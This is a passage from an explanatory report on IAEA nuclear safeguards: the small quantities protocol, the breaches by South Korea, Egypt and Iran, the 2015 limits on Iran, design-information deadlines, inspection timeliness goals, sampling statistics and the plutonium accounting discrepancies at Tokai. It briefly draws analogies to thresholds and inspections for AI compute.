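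Both formulas give the same result at 20 percent enrichment, so a state gains nothing by keeping its uranium just below that level. The exemption is better designed than the significant quantity in this respect, but its safety depends on the official estimate of how much material a weapon needs. If Cochran is right, the kilogram of plutonium that a state may exempt is a whole significant quantity.

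The IAEA standardised the small quantities protocol, a supplement to the comprehensive agreement, in 1974. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, a state qualifies if it has minimal quantities of nuclear material and none of it is in a nuclear facility. Under the original text, the state does not have to send the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material, and the agency has no right to verify material there. This is circular, because a state qualifies by having very little material and the protocol then suspends the means of checking that.

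In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to keep the protocol but revise it, according to a later resolution of the IAEA's General Conference. The revised text restored the initial report, early notice of new nuclear plants and the right to inspect. The Board also closed the protocol to states that have a nuclear facility or have decided to build one. It could not impose the new text on states with the old one, so each had to agree through an exchange of letters with the Director General.

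States have been slow to adopt the revised protocol. At the end of June 2025, 86 states had it in operation and 13 still had the original, according to the IAEA. Five states had accepted the revision over the previous year: Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia.

The IAEA has put pressure on the remaining states by no longer drawing any safeguards conclusion for those with the original protocol text, not even the narrow one about declared material. That left 15 of the 190 states under safeguards without a conclusion for 2024. Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that the agency drew conclusions for 179 states for 2025, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still urged the remaining states to update their protocols or give them up.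 The IAEA is not accusing these states by withholding a conclusion. Most of them probably have nothing to hide, but the agency has no basis for saying so.

Saudi Arabia's case worried governments most. The Board approved its protocol in June 2005, three months before the reform, so the country received the old text. It had the same light obligations as a small island state while it built its first research reactor, in Riyadh, and planned nuclear power stations. Between July 2024 and June 2025 it rescinded the protocol, which brought the suspended parts of its comprehensive agreement into effect. The IAEA can now require a full report of the country's nuclear material and send inspectors. The government gave up the exemption voluntarily, but it would have lost it anyway once it loaded fuel into the reactor.

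### Small breaches in South Korea and Egypt

A state with ordinary safeguards must declare even tiny amounts of nuclear material. Neither the significant quantity nor the small quantities protocol covers a failure to do so, and the Board has had to decide how seriously to take such breaches.

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. The experiments involved milligrams of uranium, whereas one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 million milligrams of uranium-235. The Director General also listed unreported conversion of uranium and separation of plutonium, and called the failures "a matter of serious concern". That November he reported no indication that the experiments had continued. The Board did not refer the case to the Security Council, and by 2007 the IAEA was satisfied that all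 nuclear material in South Korea was in peaceful use.

The IAEA discovered Egypt's case through its own desk work. In the 1990s the agency had begun to compare everything it knew about a state, including the composition and stated origin of its material and the designs of its plants. In 2004 it used that comparison to find inconsistencies in the information Egypt had supplied. A report to the Board in February 2005 described "repeated failures by Egypt to report nuclear material and facilities". The Board again did not refer the case to the Security Council, and in its statement for 2008 the IAEA said Egypt's account was consistent with its own findings.

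UNIDIR attributes such outcomes to the seriousness of each case and the steps the state took to correct it. In practice the Board can weigh these factors because its legal texts differ. The IAEA's statute directs it to report non-compliance to the Security Council, while the model safeguards agreement says only that it "may" do so.

The amount alone cannot explain the Board's choices. Romania's unreported reprocessing was also small, and Romania also later disclosed it voluntarily, yet the Board recorded non-compliance and informed the Security Council. Iran's undeclared work before 2003 included laser enrichment and plutonium separation, as South Korea's did, but the Board found Iran non-compliant in 2005 and cited its "history of concealment". Iran had also imported material without reporting it and misled inspectors.

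It is sensible to consider concealment, since a government that corrects its own record is a smaller risk than one that defends a false record. But doing so doesn't remove the suspicion of favouritism, because South Korea and Egypt were both close partners of the United States. A laboratory can also learn a method from a milligram experiment that it could later use on a larger scale, and the weight of the material doesn't reflect that risk.

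### The limits Iran accepted in 2015

The NPT does not limit enrichment, so any numerical ceiling on Iran's program had to come from a separate agreement. When Iran began enriching to 20 percent in 2010, the IAEA's legal complaint was that Iran had given inspectors too little notice to adjust their procedures. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend all enrichment in 2006, but Iran refused.

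That bargain was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, which Iran concluded with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), written for the US Congress, sets out its main limits:

- Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suitable for power reactor fuel.
- It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride at that level, "or the equivalent in other chemical forms". Hexafluoride is the compound that enrichment plants use, and 300 kilograms of it contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium.
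- It could enrich only at its Natanz plant, with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.
- It could hold no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors that produce plutonium.

These limits were much tighter than the IAEA's planning figures. At 3.67 percent, 202.8 kilograms of uranium contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a tenth of one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. The negotiators wanted Iran to need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon if it broke the agreement. They could tailor the limits to one country's plants, whereas the IAEA needs a figure it can apply everywhere.

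Because the limit was tight, it mattered which material counted towards it. The agreement excluded finished fuel assemblies that Russia or another supplier had made for Iran's reactors. Uranium in waste and residues in equipment were harder to classify. In 2016 the Joint Commission, made up of the participating governments, agreed that Iran need not count some of this material because nobody could practically recover it. The commission kept its decisions confidential until that December.

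The physicist David Albright, whose research institute had revealed the exceptions in September, argued that the participants had made them so that Iran could qualify for sanctions relief on time. The US State Department denied that the commission had loosened any commitment. Leaving out unrecoverable uranium was reasonable in principle, but under a 300-kilogram limit, whether even modest residues were counted could determine whether Iran complied. Outsiders couldn't check the commission's reasoning while it was secret.

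Iran also exceeded the heavy water limit twice in the early years of the agreement. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless concludes that Iran complied with its obligations at that time. The Joint Commission monitored the agreement but had no power to rule on compliance, which each government judged for itself. The governments evidently preferred tolerating a brief excess to losing the agreement.

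### From 3.67 to 60 percent

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. A year later Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, announced that Iran would cut back its commitments. In July 2019 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had begun to exceed the limits. Iran later enriched to 20 percent and, from April 2021, to 60 percent. Inspectors subsequently found particles at the Fordow plant enriched to 83.7 percent. The IAEA treated the matter as resolved after discussions with Iran.

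Iran relied on paragraph 26 of the agreement, where it had said it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The US government accepted that the text allowed this. Britain, France and Germany rejected the argument, and in August 2025 they triggered a procedure that restored the old Security Council resolutions the following month. Iran, China and Russia dispute the procedure's validity.

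The Council's order to suspend enrichment ended in January 2016, when the agreement took effect, and did not return until September 2025. According to American and Iranian officials, as of spring 2026 Iran had not resumed enrichment after the strikes of June 2025. It therefore produced its 60 percent uranium while the only numerical limit on its enrichment was in an agreement that the United States had already left.

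Highly enriched uranium has some peaceful uses, including fuel for certain research reactors. But in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), Britain and its partners cited an IAEA observation that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent.

### Why a limit near the top warns late

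Measured by effort, uranium enriched to 60 percent is much more than two-thirds of the way to weapons grade, which is usually about 90 percent. Enrichment removes unwanted atoms, nearly all of them uranium-238, and most of those are gone by the time the uranium is suitable for a power reactor. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant kept all seven, it would have to remove the following share of the other atoms to reach each level.

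| Enrichment | Where the figure appears | Uranium-238 atoms left with the 7 of uranium-235 | Share of uranium-238 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | 993 | None |
| 3.67 percent | Limit in the 2015 agreement | 184 | 81 percent |
| 20 percent | IAEA's line for highly enriched uranium | 28 | 97 percent |
| 60 percent | Iran's product from 2021 | 5 | Over 99 percent |
| 90 percent | Typical weapons grade | 1 | Over 99.9 percent |

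Real plants lose some uranium-235 during enrichment, and the work is spread somewhat more evenly than a count of atoms suggests, but the pattern still holds. In one of Cochran's examples, a plant that starts with reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent needs over 80 percent less work to produce a significant quantity of weapons-grade material than one that starts with natural uranium.

A rule that took effect only at 60 or 90 percent would therefore apply only after almost all the enrichment work was done. The 2015 limit applied at a much lower level, but a country with many tonnes of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the work on all of it, so the negotiators also limited the size of the stock. Anyone who sets a threshold for another technology, such as the computing power used to train AI models, has to ask how much of the dangerous work can be done below it.

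### Iran's stock in significant quantities

The IAEA's last figures for Iran's enriched uranium stock date from June 2025, and the agency has since been unable to verify where the material is. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) gives them as 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. The total is about 45 times the amount the 2015 agreement allowed.

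If all of the highly enriched uranium is at 60 percent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. The IAEA describes it as enriched "up to" 60 percent, so 10.6 is the upper limit.

This figure measures the stock against a standard amount and is not a count of weapons, though news reports often turn it into "enough for ten bombs". Iran would probably enrich the uranium further, then convert it to metal and shape it, losing some at each step. The number of weapons would also depend on their design. According to Cochran, the bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 contained about 64 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, well over one significant quantity. With the smaller unit he proposed, the same Iranian stock would come to about 85 significant quantities.

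The 10.6 figure also leaves out the other requirements for a weapon, including a working design, and a government's decision to build one. US officials have repeatedly said that Iran has not made that decision. The figure does show how far the stock exceeds the amount whose loss IAEA inspections aim to detect, which is a single significant quantity. Iran accumulated about ten times that amount in declared plants while inspectors were visiting them.

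## Setting the date: when a plant must be reported and how often it is inspected

The IAEA could follow the growth of Iran's stock because Iran had told it about the enrichment plants and inspectors kept returning to them. Safeguards therefore need a deadline for states to report a new plant and a maximum interval between checks on declared material. Governments know both in advance, so one that wanted a weapon could spend years building a plant before it had to report it, or remove material the day after inspectors left.

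### From 180 days to the decision to build

Every comprehensive safeguards agreement comes with Subsidiary Arrangements, in which the state and the IAEA settle the practical details. Code 3.1 of these sets the date by which the state must give the IAEA design information, which describes a plant's layout, equipment and capacity. Inspectors use it to plan where to put cameras and seals, and to check that nobody has built in a hidden route for removing material.

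The safeguards agreement requires this information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant. The original Code 3.1 set a specific deadline, normally at least 180 days before the material was due to arrive. An enrichment plant or a reactor takes years to build, so a state could lawfully finish most of the work before reporting the plant. Inspectors then had six months to plan safeguards for a nearly complete building.

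The discovery of Iraq's undeclared programme in 1991 made this look too generous. Hibbs (2015) explains in *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* that earlier reporting of design information was among the IAEA's first changes afterwards because it needed no new legal authority. In 1992 the Board revised Code 3.1 to require a state to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and fuller information as the project moves through design, construction and commissioning.

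The revision bound a state only once it agreed, and Iran did not agree until February 2003, six months after an exile group had exposed Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran could argue that it had not reported Natanz late, because the 180-day rule still applied to Iran and no nuclear material had arrived at the plant.

### Iran returns to the old rule

In March 2007 Iran's cabinet ordered the country's atomic energy organisation to stop reporting plants at the decision stage. The cabinet was reacting to a Security Council resolution that had just tightened sanctions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEO* (2007). Iran claimed in its announcement that the NPT requires only six months' notice. That figure comes from the old Code 3.1, not the treaty.

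The IAEA replied that Iran could not return to the old rule on its own. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the two sides change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement, and the IAEA had not agreed. In the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), the agency's lawyer told the Board that Iran's conduct was "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary Arrangements, but that it was "difficult to conclude" that following the old rule was in itself non-compliance with the safeguards agreement. The IAEA had accepted 180 days as sufficient for some 22 years under the same treaty language. More than 60 states with the old small quantities protocol had no duty comparable to the revised rule, and neither did 27 NPT parties that had no safeguards agreement in force.

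Iran also cited the old rule to keep inspectors out of its heavy-water reactor at Arak, arguing that a visit to check the design was not justified if design information was not yet due. The Legal Adviser rejected this argument more firmly. He explained that Code 3.1 governs when a state sends information, while a different article gives the IAEA a continuing right to verify information it already has. He therefore considered the refusal inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Iran let inspectors back into the reactor site in August 2009.

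### Fordow

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. The site, called Fordow, is in the mountains near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching it for some time.

Inspectors spent two days at Fordow in late October and had access to the whole plant. It had space for about 3,000 centrifuges, and much of the piping and electrical equipment was in place, but they found no centrifuges. Iran said that it had brought in no nuclear material and planned to start operating in 2011. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), Iran said it wanted a protected site where enrichment could continue because Natanz was under threat of military attack.

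Whether Iran's September letter was on time depends on which version of Code 3.1 applied. If material had arrived at the start of 2011, the 180-day rule would have required notice by July 2010, so Iran was more than nine months early. Under the revised rule, Iran was about two years late even if construction began in the second half of 2007, as it said.

The IAEA doubted that account. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. Iran said it had taken over an existing protected site, which could explain the earlier construction. The IAEA asked to see the original drawings and interview the project manager. By November 2015 Iran had still not supplied all the information requested about its decision to build, according to the Congressional Research Service.

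The missing date didn't affect the legal result, because Iran's notification was late under every candidate date. The Board adopted a resolution in November 2009 calling the failure to notify "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary Arrangements, but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Some critics wanted a harsher judgment. New Paradigms Forum's commentary at the time, *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, called the delay a safeguards violation on the ground that the revised code was legally binding.

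Iran's claim that it could drop the revised rule on its own was weak. If either side could cancel the arrangement by letter, inspectors would get no warning in the cases where they need it. But the Legal Adviser's doubts show why the rule had little force. The Board had put the duty in a technical annex, under a treaty article vague enough to also permit the old practice.

The delay also affected what the IAEA could conclude about the rest of the country. Its inspectors had just learned of a large plant at an advanced stage of construction, and they had to ask how many others existed. Iran replied that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. The IAEA then asked whether Iran had decided to build any, since only the revised rule covered plants that were planned but not yet under construction.

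Iran applied the revised code again from January 2016, as part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and stopped in February 2021. Its legal argument had changed by then. *Ambassador's Letter to UNSC Regarding E3's Anti-Iran Positions*, from Iran's Mission to the UN, described the code as a transparency measure under the 2015 agreement and said Iran could drop it once the United States had reimposed sanctions. This argument is hard to reconcile with the dates, because Iran had accepted the code twelve years before that agreement. The Board rejected the argument again in a resolution (IAEA, 2026) that called the code a legal obligation Iran could not suspend unilaterally.

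Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities that does not apply the revised rule, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In 2023 the agency found information about planned Iranian reactors on the website of Iran's atomic energy organisation, but it had received no design information for them.

### The plant at Isfahan

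On 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran non-compliant for the second time, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Its letter said that Iran "intends to establish" the plant, but also that inspectors could examine the design information at the facility. The IAEA asked for immediate access, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to go on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

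Iran cannot fairly be blamed for that cancellation, but it has not allowed a visit since. When the IAEA renewed its request in February 2026, Iran answered that the plant had come under military attack and that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances. The IAEA then proposed starting with the design documents, at an office in Tehran if necessary, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Inspectors could have read the plans there without entering a bombed site.

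By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan, where the agency thinks Iran also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The IAEA therefore cannot tell whether Iran met even the old deadline. A notice on 12 June 2025 would have satisfied the 180-day rule if no nuclear material was due at the new plant before 9 December. If Iran had already brought nuclear material into the plant, the notice was late under both versions of Code 3.1. Uranium that Iran stored elsewhere in the tunnels for other declared plants would not count as material in the new plant.

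### How long inspectors can stay away

Once a plant holds declared material, the IAEA must decide how often to inspect it. It derives its timeliness goals, the target times for detecting a diversion, from conversion times. A conversion time is an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive, excluding the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Cochran lists both sets of times, which apply where the IAEA cannot rule out undeclared nuclear work.

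| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Irradiated fuel takes longer to convert because a state must first separate the plutonium or uranium from intensely radioactive waste, and low-enriched uranium takes longer because it needs further enrichment. The estimates assume that the state already has working conversion plants, tested processes and the assembled non-nuclear parts of the weapon. If the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it can set longer timeliness goals for that state, because the secret plants needed for fast conversion are then unlikely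 to exist.

Inspections in Iran are long overdue by these goals. At the end of July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that the agency's goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that a check of Iran's declared stock was already late. By mid-November 2026 inspectors had not verified that stock for about seventeen months.

### Iraq's plan to use the gap

Iraq tried to exploit the interval between inspections in 1990. After invading Kuwait that August, its government ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel of its research reactors near Baghdad. Iraq had declared this fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied. Its hidden enrichment programme was not yet producing enough uranium for a weapon, so the government planned to use the reactor fuel to build one by April 1991.

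IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's reactors about every six months. In November 1990 they checked the fuel, some of it unused and some irradiated, and found all of it. They were not due back until the following spring. The IAEA estimated that a prepared state would need one to three weeks to convert unused fuel and one to three months to convert irradiated fuel. Iraq could in principle have begun after the November visit and finished before the next one.

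Iraq was less prepared than those estimates assume. It had not completed a weapon design, and the work was behind schedule when the air war began in January 1991. Bombing damaged the site before Iraq had extracted any uranium from the fuel, and inspectors later accounted for the material. The plan became known only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Routine inspections had not uncovered it because the fuel count was correct until Iraq removed the fuel.

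Iraq's government saw the inspection schedule as an opportunity. It had little to fear from the November inspection, which gave it a clean result and several months without another visit. The case doesn't prove that a six-month gap is enough time to build a bomb, because Iraq might well have missed its April target even without the war.

### Are the goals too long?

Cochran considered the conversion time for metal realistic. He calculated that American scientists made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. The one-month goal puzzled him because it was three to four times the estimated conversion time. A state that took metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished parts almost three weeks before inspectors returned.

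Cochran raised a similar objection about irradiated fuel. The three-month goal matches the top of the estimated range, but a state with its own reprocessing plant could divert plutonium it had already separated. He argued that such a state should be judged by the shorter time for unirradiated compounds.

Meeting the goals would not answer his objection that diplomats could not react in time. For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, he thought a month gave diplomats too little time to respond and was also too long to allow for detection.

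The IAEA treats its goals, like the significant quantity, as guidelines for planning. It calls them "performance targets", which set how often and how intensively it must inspect to give assurance about declared material. They do not guarantee that the agency will catch a violator before the violator has a weapon. The conversion times also assume that a state has completed every other step, and few governments have.

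This defends the one-year goal for low-enriched uranium reasonably well, but the one-month goal for metal less well. The IAEA's glossary says that where undeclared plants may exist, detection time "should correspond approximately to estimated conversion times", and the estimate for metal is only seven to ten days. Practical limits probably explain the one-month goal better, since inspecting every such store weekly would take far more staff.

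The IAEA has struggled to meet even the existing goals. Cochran noted that limited resources and resistance from governments kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the number of significant quantities under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of days inspectors worked stayed roughly constant. Timely inspections of declared material also do not help if the illicit work is elsewhere. Roberts found that in the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the agency appeared to have formally met its timeliness goals, though it detected the violation in only one, North Korea.

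Inspectors can make a long interval harder to exploit by coming at unpredictable times. At Natanz, they added 31 unannounced inspections to the scheduled ones between March 2007 and November 2009, and cameras and seals covered the enrichment equipment between visits. Iraq's planners had worked from a predictable calendar, but with random visits a government risks discovery on every day of the operation, even if the average interval stays the same.

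### Reporting a decision or a finished plant

A rule that requires states to report a plant when they decide to build it gives the most warning, but that decision can be hard to date. Officials may approve a study, then a site, then a budget, and the government can later say it decided at whichever step suits it. The IAEA could show a breach at Fordow because Iran itself dated its decision to two years before its letter. If Iran had claimed to have decided in August 2009, inspectors would have needed its internal documents or another government's intelligence to disprove the claim.

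Inspectors can establish much more easily that nuclear material has arrived, because uranium leaves traces they can sample. A state that has uranium in a plant it never reported is plainly in breach. But by then the plant is built, and other governments have at most a few months to respond. Legislators who require notice of AI training runs face a similar choice about when notice is due.

Early notice can also expose a state to attack. Iran said that it built Fordow because Natanz might be bombed, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed plants that Iran had declared. A government that fears an attack has a reason to delay revealing a new site, whether or not it wants a weapon. This fear does not excuse a breach, but it makes full compliance less likely in the countries where early warning matters most.

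The revised Code 3.1 partly addresses the problem by requiring more information at each stage of a project. Drafters could strengthen such a rule by tying some of those stages to events that can be dated from satellite images, such as the start of excavation. Satellite images alone would still not show what a building is for. Images of Fordow recorded years of construction, but establishing that the tunnels would hold centrifuges took Iran's letter, a visit, and design details from other governments.

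## Checking what was declared: sampling and measurement error

Inspectors at a declared plant have a few days to check the operator's records. They cannot open every container, and if the plant handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, they cannot measure all of it exactly. They can therefore miss a real loss because they checked the wrong containers or because measurement error hid it. Measurement error can also make plutonium seem to be missing when nobody has taken any.

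### How many containers to open

Suppose an operator declares a store of 1,000 containers, each holding 0.5 kilograms of plutonium. A state that wanted one significant quantity, eight kilograms, would have to empty 16 of them. Inspectors choose containers at random and check enough to make it likely that at least one of the 16 is in the sample. One is enough because the IAEA counts a single false item as a detection and then investigates.

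The IAEA (1982), in a statistical volume of its safeguards manual, gives a formula for the sample size:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

N is the number of containers, d is the number the state would have to empty, and b is the accepted chance of missing all the empty ones. If inspectors check n containers, they miss any given empty one with probability 1 − n/N, and miss all d with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives n = N(1 − b^(1/d)). With N = 1,000, d = 16 and b = 0.05, inspectors need to check 171 containers.

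Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the formula is an approximation because it ignores the fact that inspectors don't pick the same container twice. A closer version in the manual gives a sample of 170. The accepted risk of non-detection affects the sample size more. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, gave the agency's goal as a 90 percent chance of detection, which would reduce the sample to 135.

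The share of containers that inspectors must check depends only on d, so a store twice as large needs twice as many checks. The same would be true if inspectors sampled AI chips in a data centre.

If the state takes only four kilograms, it empties eight containers, and the same 171 checks have about a 78 percent chance of finding at least one. Restoring the chance to 95 percent would take 313 checks. This agrees with Moore's estimate that halving the significant quantity would roughly double the inspection work.

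A state gains nothing by splitting the eight kilograms between two such stores. It would have about a 22 percent chance of escaping detection in each, but only a 5 percent chance in both. Spreading the diversion over two years would be worse for the state if the emptied containers stayed in the store, because inspectors could find any of the 16 at the second inspection.

The formula also assumes that every container holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens if amounts vary and the operator empties as few containers as possible. In the example, if eight of the containers held a full kilogram each, the state could take a significant quantity from those eight alone, and the chance of detection would again be 78 percent.

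### Half-empty containers

A state could also take only part of the plutonium from each container but do so across more containers. Inspectors then need to check fewer containers to include an affected one in their sample, but they need more accurate instruments to detect the loss. The measurement uncertainties in the table come from Nuclear Engineering International.

| How the state takes eight kilograms | Containers affected | Missing from each | Containers to check | Method |
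|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empties them | 16 | All 500 grams | 171 | Counting and simple tests |
| Takes half | 32 | 250 grams | 90 | Weighing and radiation measurements, uncertain by 1 to 10 percent |
| Takes a little from every one | 1,000 | 8 grams | A small number | Laboratory analysis, uncertain by 0.1 to 1 percent |

Inspectors don't know which approach a state might choose, so they must combine all these methods. They also compare their own measurements with the operator's for the same items. A small difference in one container means little, but if the operator's figures are consistently higher, the facility may have lost material that its records still include.

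### Plutonium in pipes and tanks

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates the plutonium. Until the plutonium is back in containers, inspectors cannot count it as separate items, so they rely on a material balance. This adds what entered the plant to the opening stock, then subtracts what left and the closing stock. The remainder is called material unaccounted for. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 8,000, ships out 7,950 and ends with 140, then 10 kilograms are unaccounted for.

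The result is almost never zero, even in a plant that has diverted nothing, because every term in the balance contains some measurement error. It can be negative, showing an apparent gain of plutonium. Statisticians describe the combined error by its standard deviation. About two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

Inspectors investigate when the measured loss of material exceeds an alarm level. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, that level is 1.645 standard deviations of the measurement error. If a state diverts exactly that amount, inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of noticing, because the error is as likely to push the result below the alarm level as above it. The chance reaches 95 percent only when the loss is twice the alarm level, or 3.29 standard deviations.

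Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. For a plant of that size, an overall uncertainty of 1 percent would mean a standard deviation of 80 kilograms and an alarm level of about 132 kilograms.

| Plutonium diverted in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 percent |
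| 8 kg | 1 | 6 percent |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26 percent |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64 percent |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95 percent |

The annual balance therefore gives almost no information about whether one significant quantity has been lost. Detecting a loss of eight kilograms with 95 percent probability would require an overall uncertainty of about 0.03 percent at the plant. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many of the relevant measurements are uncertain by at least a few tenths of a percent.

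If inspectors halved the alarm level to catch smaller losses, the false alarm rate would rise from 5 to 21 percent. Frequent false alarms could make inspectors take each alarm less seriously, which would leave the plant less well protected than before.

Until the mid-1980s the IAEA dealt with this problem by applying a looser standard to larger plants. Its accounting goal was eight kilograms of plutonium or 3.3 percent of the plant's yearly throughput, whichever was larger. For the plant in the example, 3.3 percent is 264 kilograms. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not depend on the size of the plant, so the goal reflected what instruments could measure. The agency later dropped this goal, and its 1991 inspection criteria did not mention it.

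Cochran estimated that a state with a large reprocessing plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it. His figure follows from the measurement error, but in practice inspectors also rely on physical barriers and observation.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan has the longest public record of this problem in a non-nuclear-weapon state. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, reports that officials admitted in May 1994 that about 70 kilograms of plutonium, almost nine significant quantities, had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes at Tokai. These sealed cabinets, in which workers handle dangerous material, were part of a line that made reactor fuel. The plutonium had never left the building, but a spokesman for the operator said nobody had expected so much to stick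 there.

A larger discrepancy emerged in January 2003 at the Tokai reprocessing plant. Since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the power stations said they had sent, a gap of almost 26 significant quantities. The power stations had calculated the plutonium in their spent fuel, whereas Tokai measured it after dissolving the fuel. Specialists call this a shipper/receiver difference and treat it separately from material unaccounted for, because the operator's balance starts only once the plant has measured the incoming plutonium.

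In April 2003 Japan's science ministry published an explanation that it had worked out with the operator and the IAEA:

- 106 kilograms had gone into liquid waste without passing through the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium.
- 29 kilograms had disappeared through radioactive decay before that measurement.
- 12 kilograms had stuck to the metal tubes that once held the fuel.

This left 59 kilograms, or about 0.9 percent of all the plutonium processed, which the ministry considered reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation. Most of the correction came from plutonium that the plant had failed to measure properly, although the Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry had blamed a computational error. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

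The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste until 1996, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

The Japanese explanation is convincing for much of the plutonium, because technicians could find it in the waste and measure it. But the remaining 59 kilograms are still more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA cannot tell from the accounts alone whether a discrepancy of that size over 25 years reflects ordinary error or a slow diversion, so its confidence has to rest largely on its other checks. There is no public evidence of a diversion.

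Britain's Sellafield site reported nearly 30 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for in 2005. Britain's atomic energy authority called the figure "within international standards" and said it had no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. Britain already had nuclear weapons and had no need to steal from its own plant, so ordinary error is a likely explanation there too.

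### Shorter periods, continuous measurement and cameras

Defenders of safeguards at large plants reply that inspectors don't have to wait for an annual balance. If the plant in the example calculates a balance every month, each one covers about 667 kilograms of plutonium. An uncertainty of 1 percent is then 6.7 kilograms, and inspectors could detect an abrupt loss of about 22 kilograms with 95 percent probability, compared with 263 kilograms for the annual balance.

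This is a large improvement, but the calculation is optimistic because it leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the start and end of each month. The British reprocessing plant THORP could hold almost 600 kilograms in its process area, so a 1 percent error in measuring that amount would add about six kilograms. More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, an honest operator has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

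Slow diversion is harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors do not. If an instrument always reads 1 percent too high, the error recurs in all twelve monthly balances and still totals 80 kilograms by the end of the year. In 1995 IAEA officials acknowledged biases of more than 1 percent in measurements of plutonium solutions, ten times the target.

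Near-real-time accountancy goes further. Operators measure or estimate the plutonium in tanks and equipment every day or week, and analysts look for a trend against a baseline from a period when they are confident that nobody diverted anything. A 1985 German study estimated that the method could detect an abrupt loss of about 17 kilograms, or a gradual one of 24 kilograms, at a large plant. Some specialists hoped to reach eight kilograms for abrupt losses. These estimates are old, but even the less hopeful ones are far smaller than the losses an annual balance can detect.

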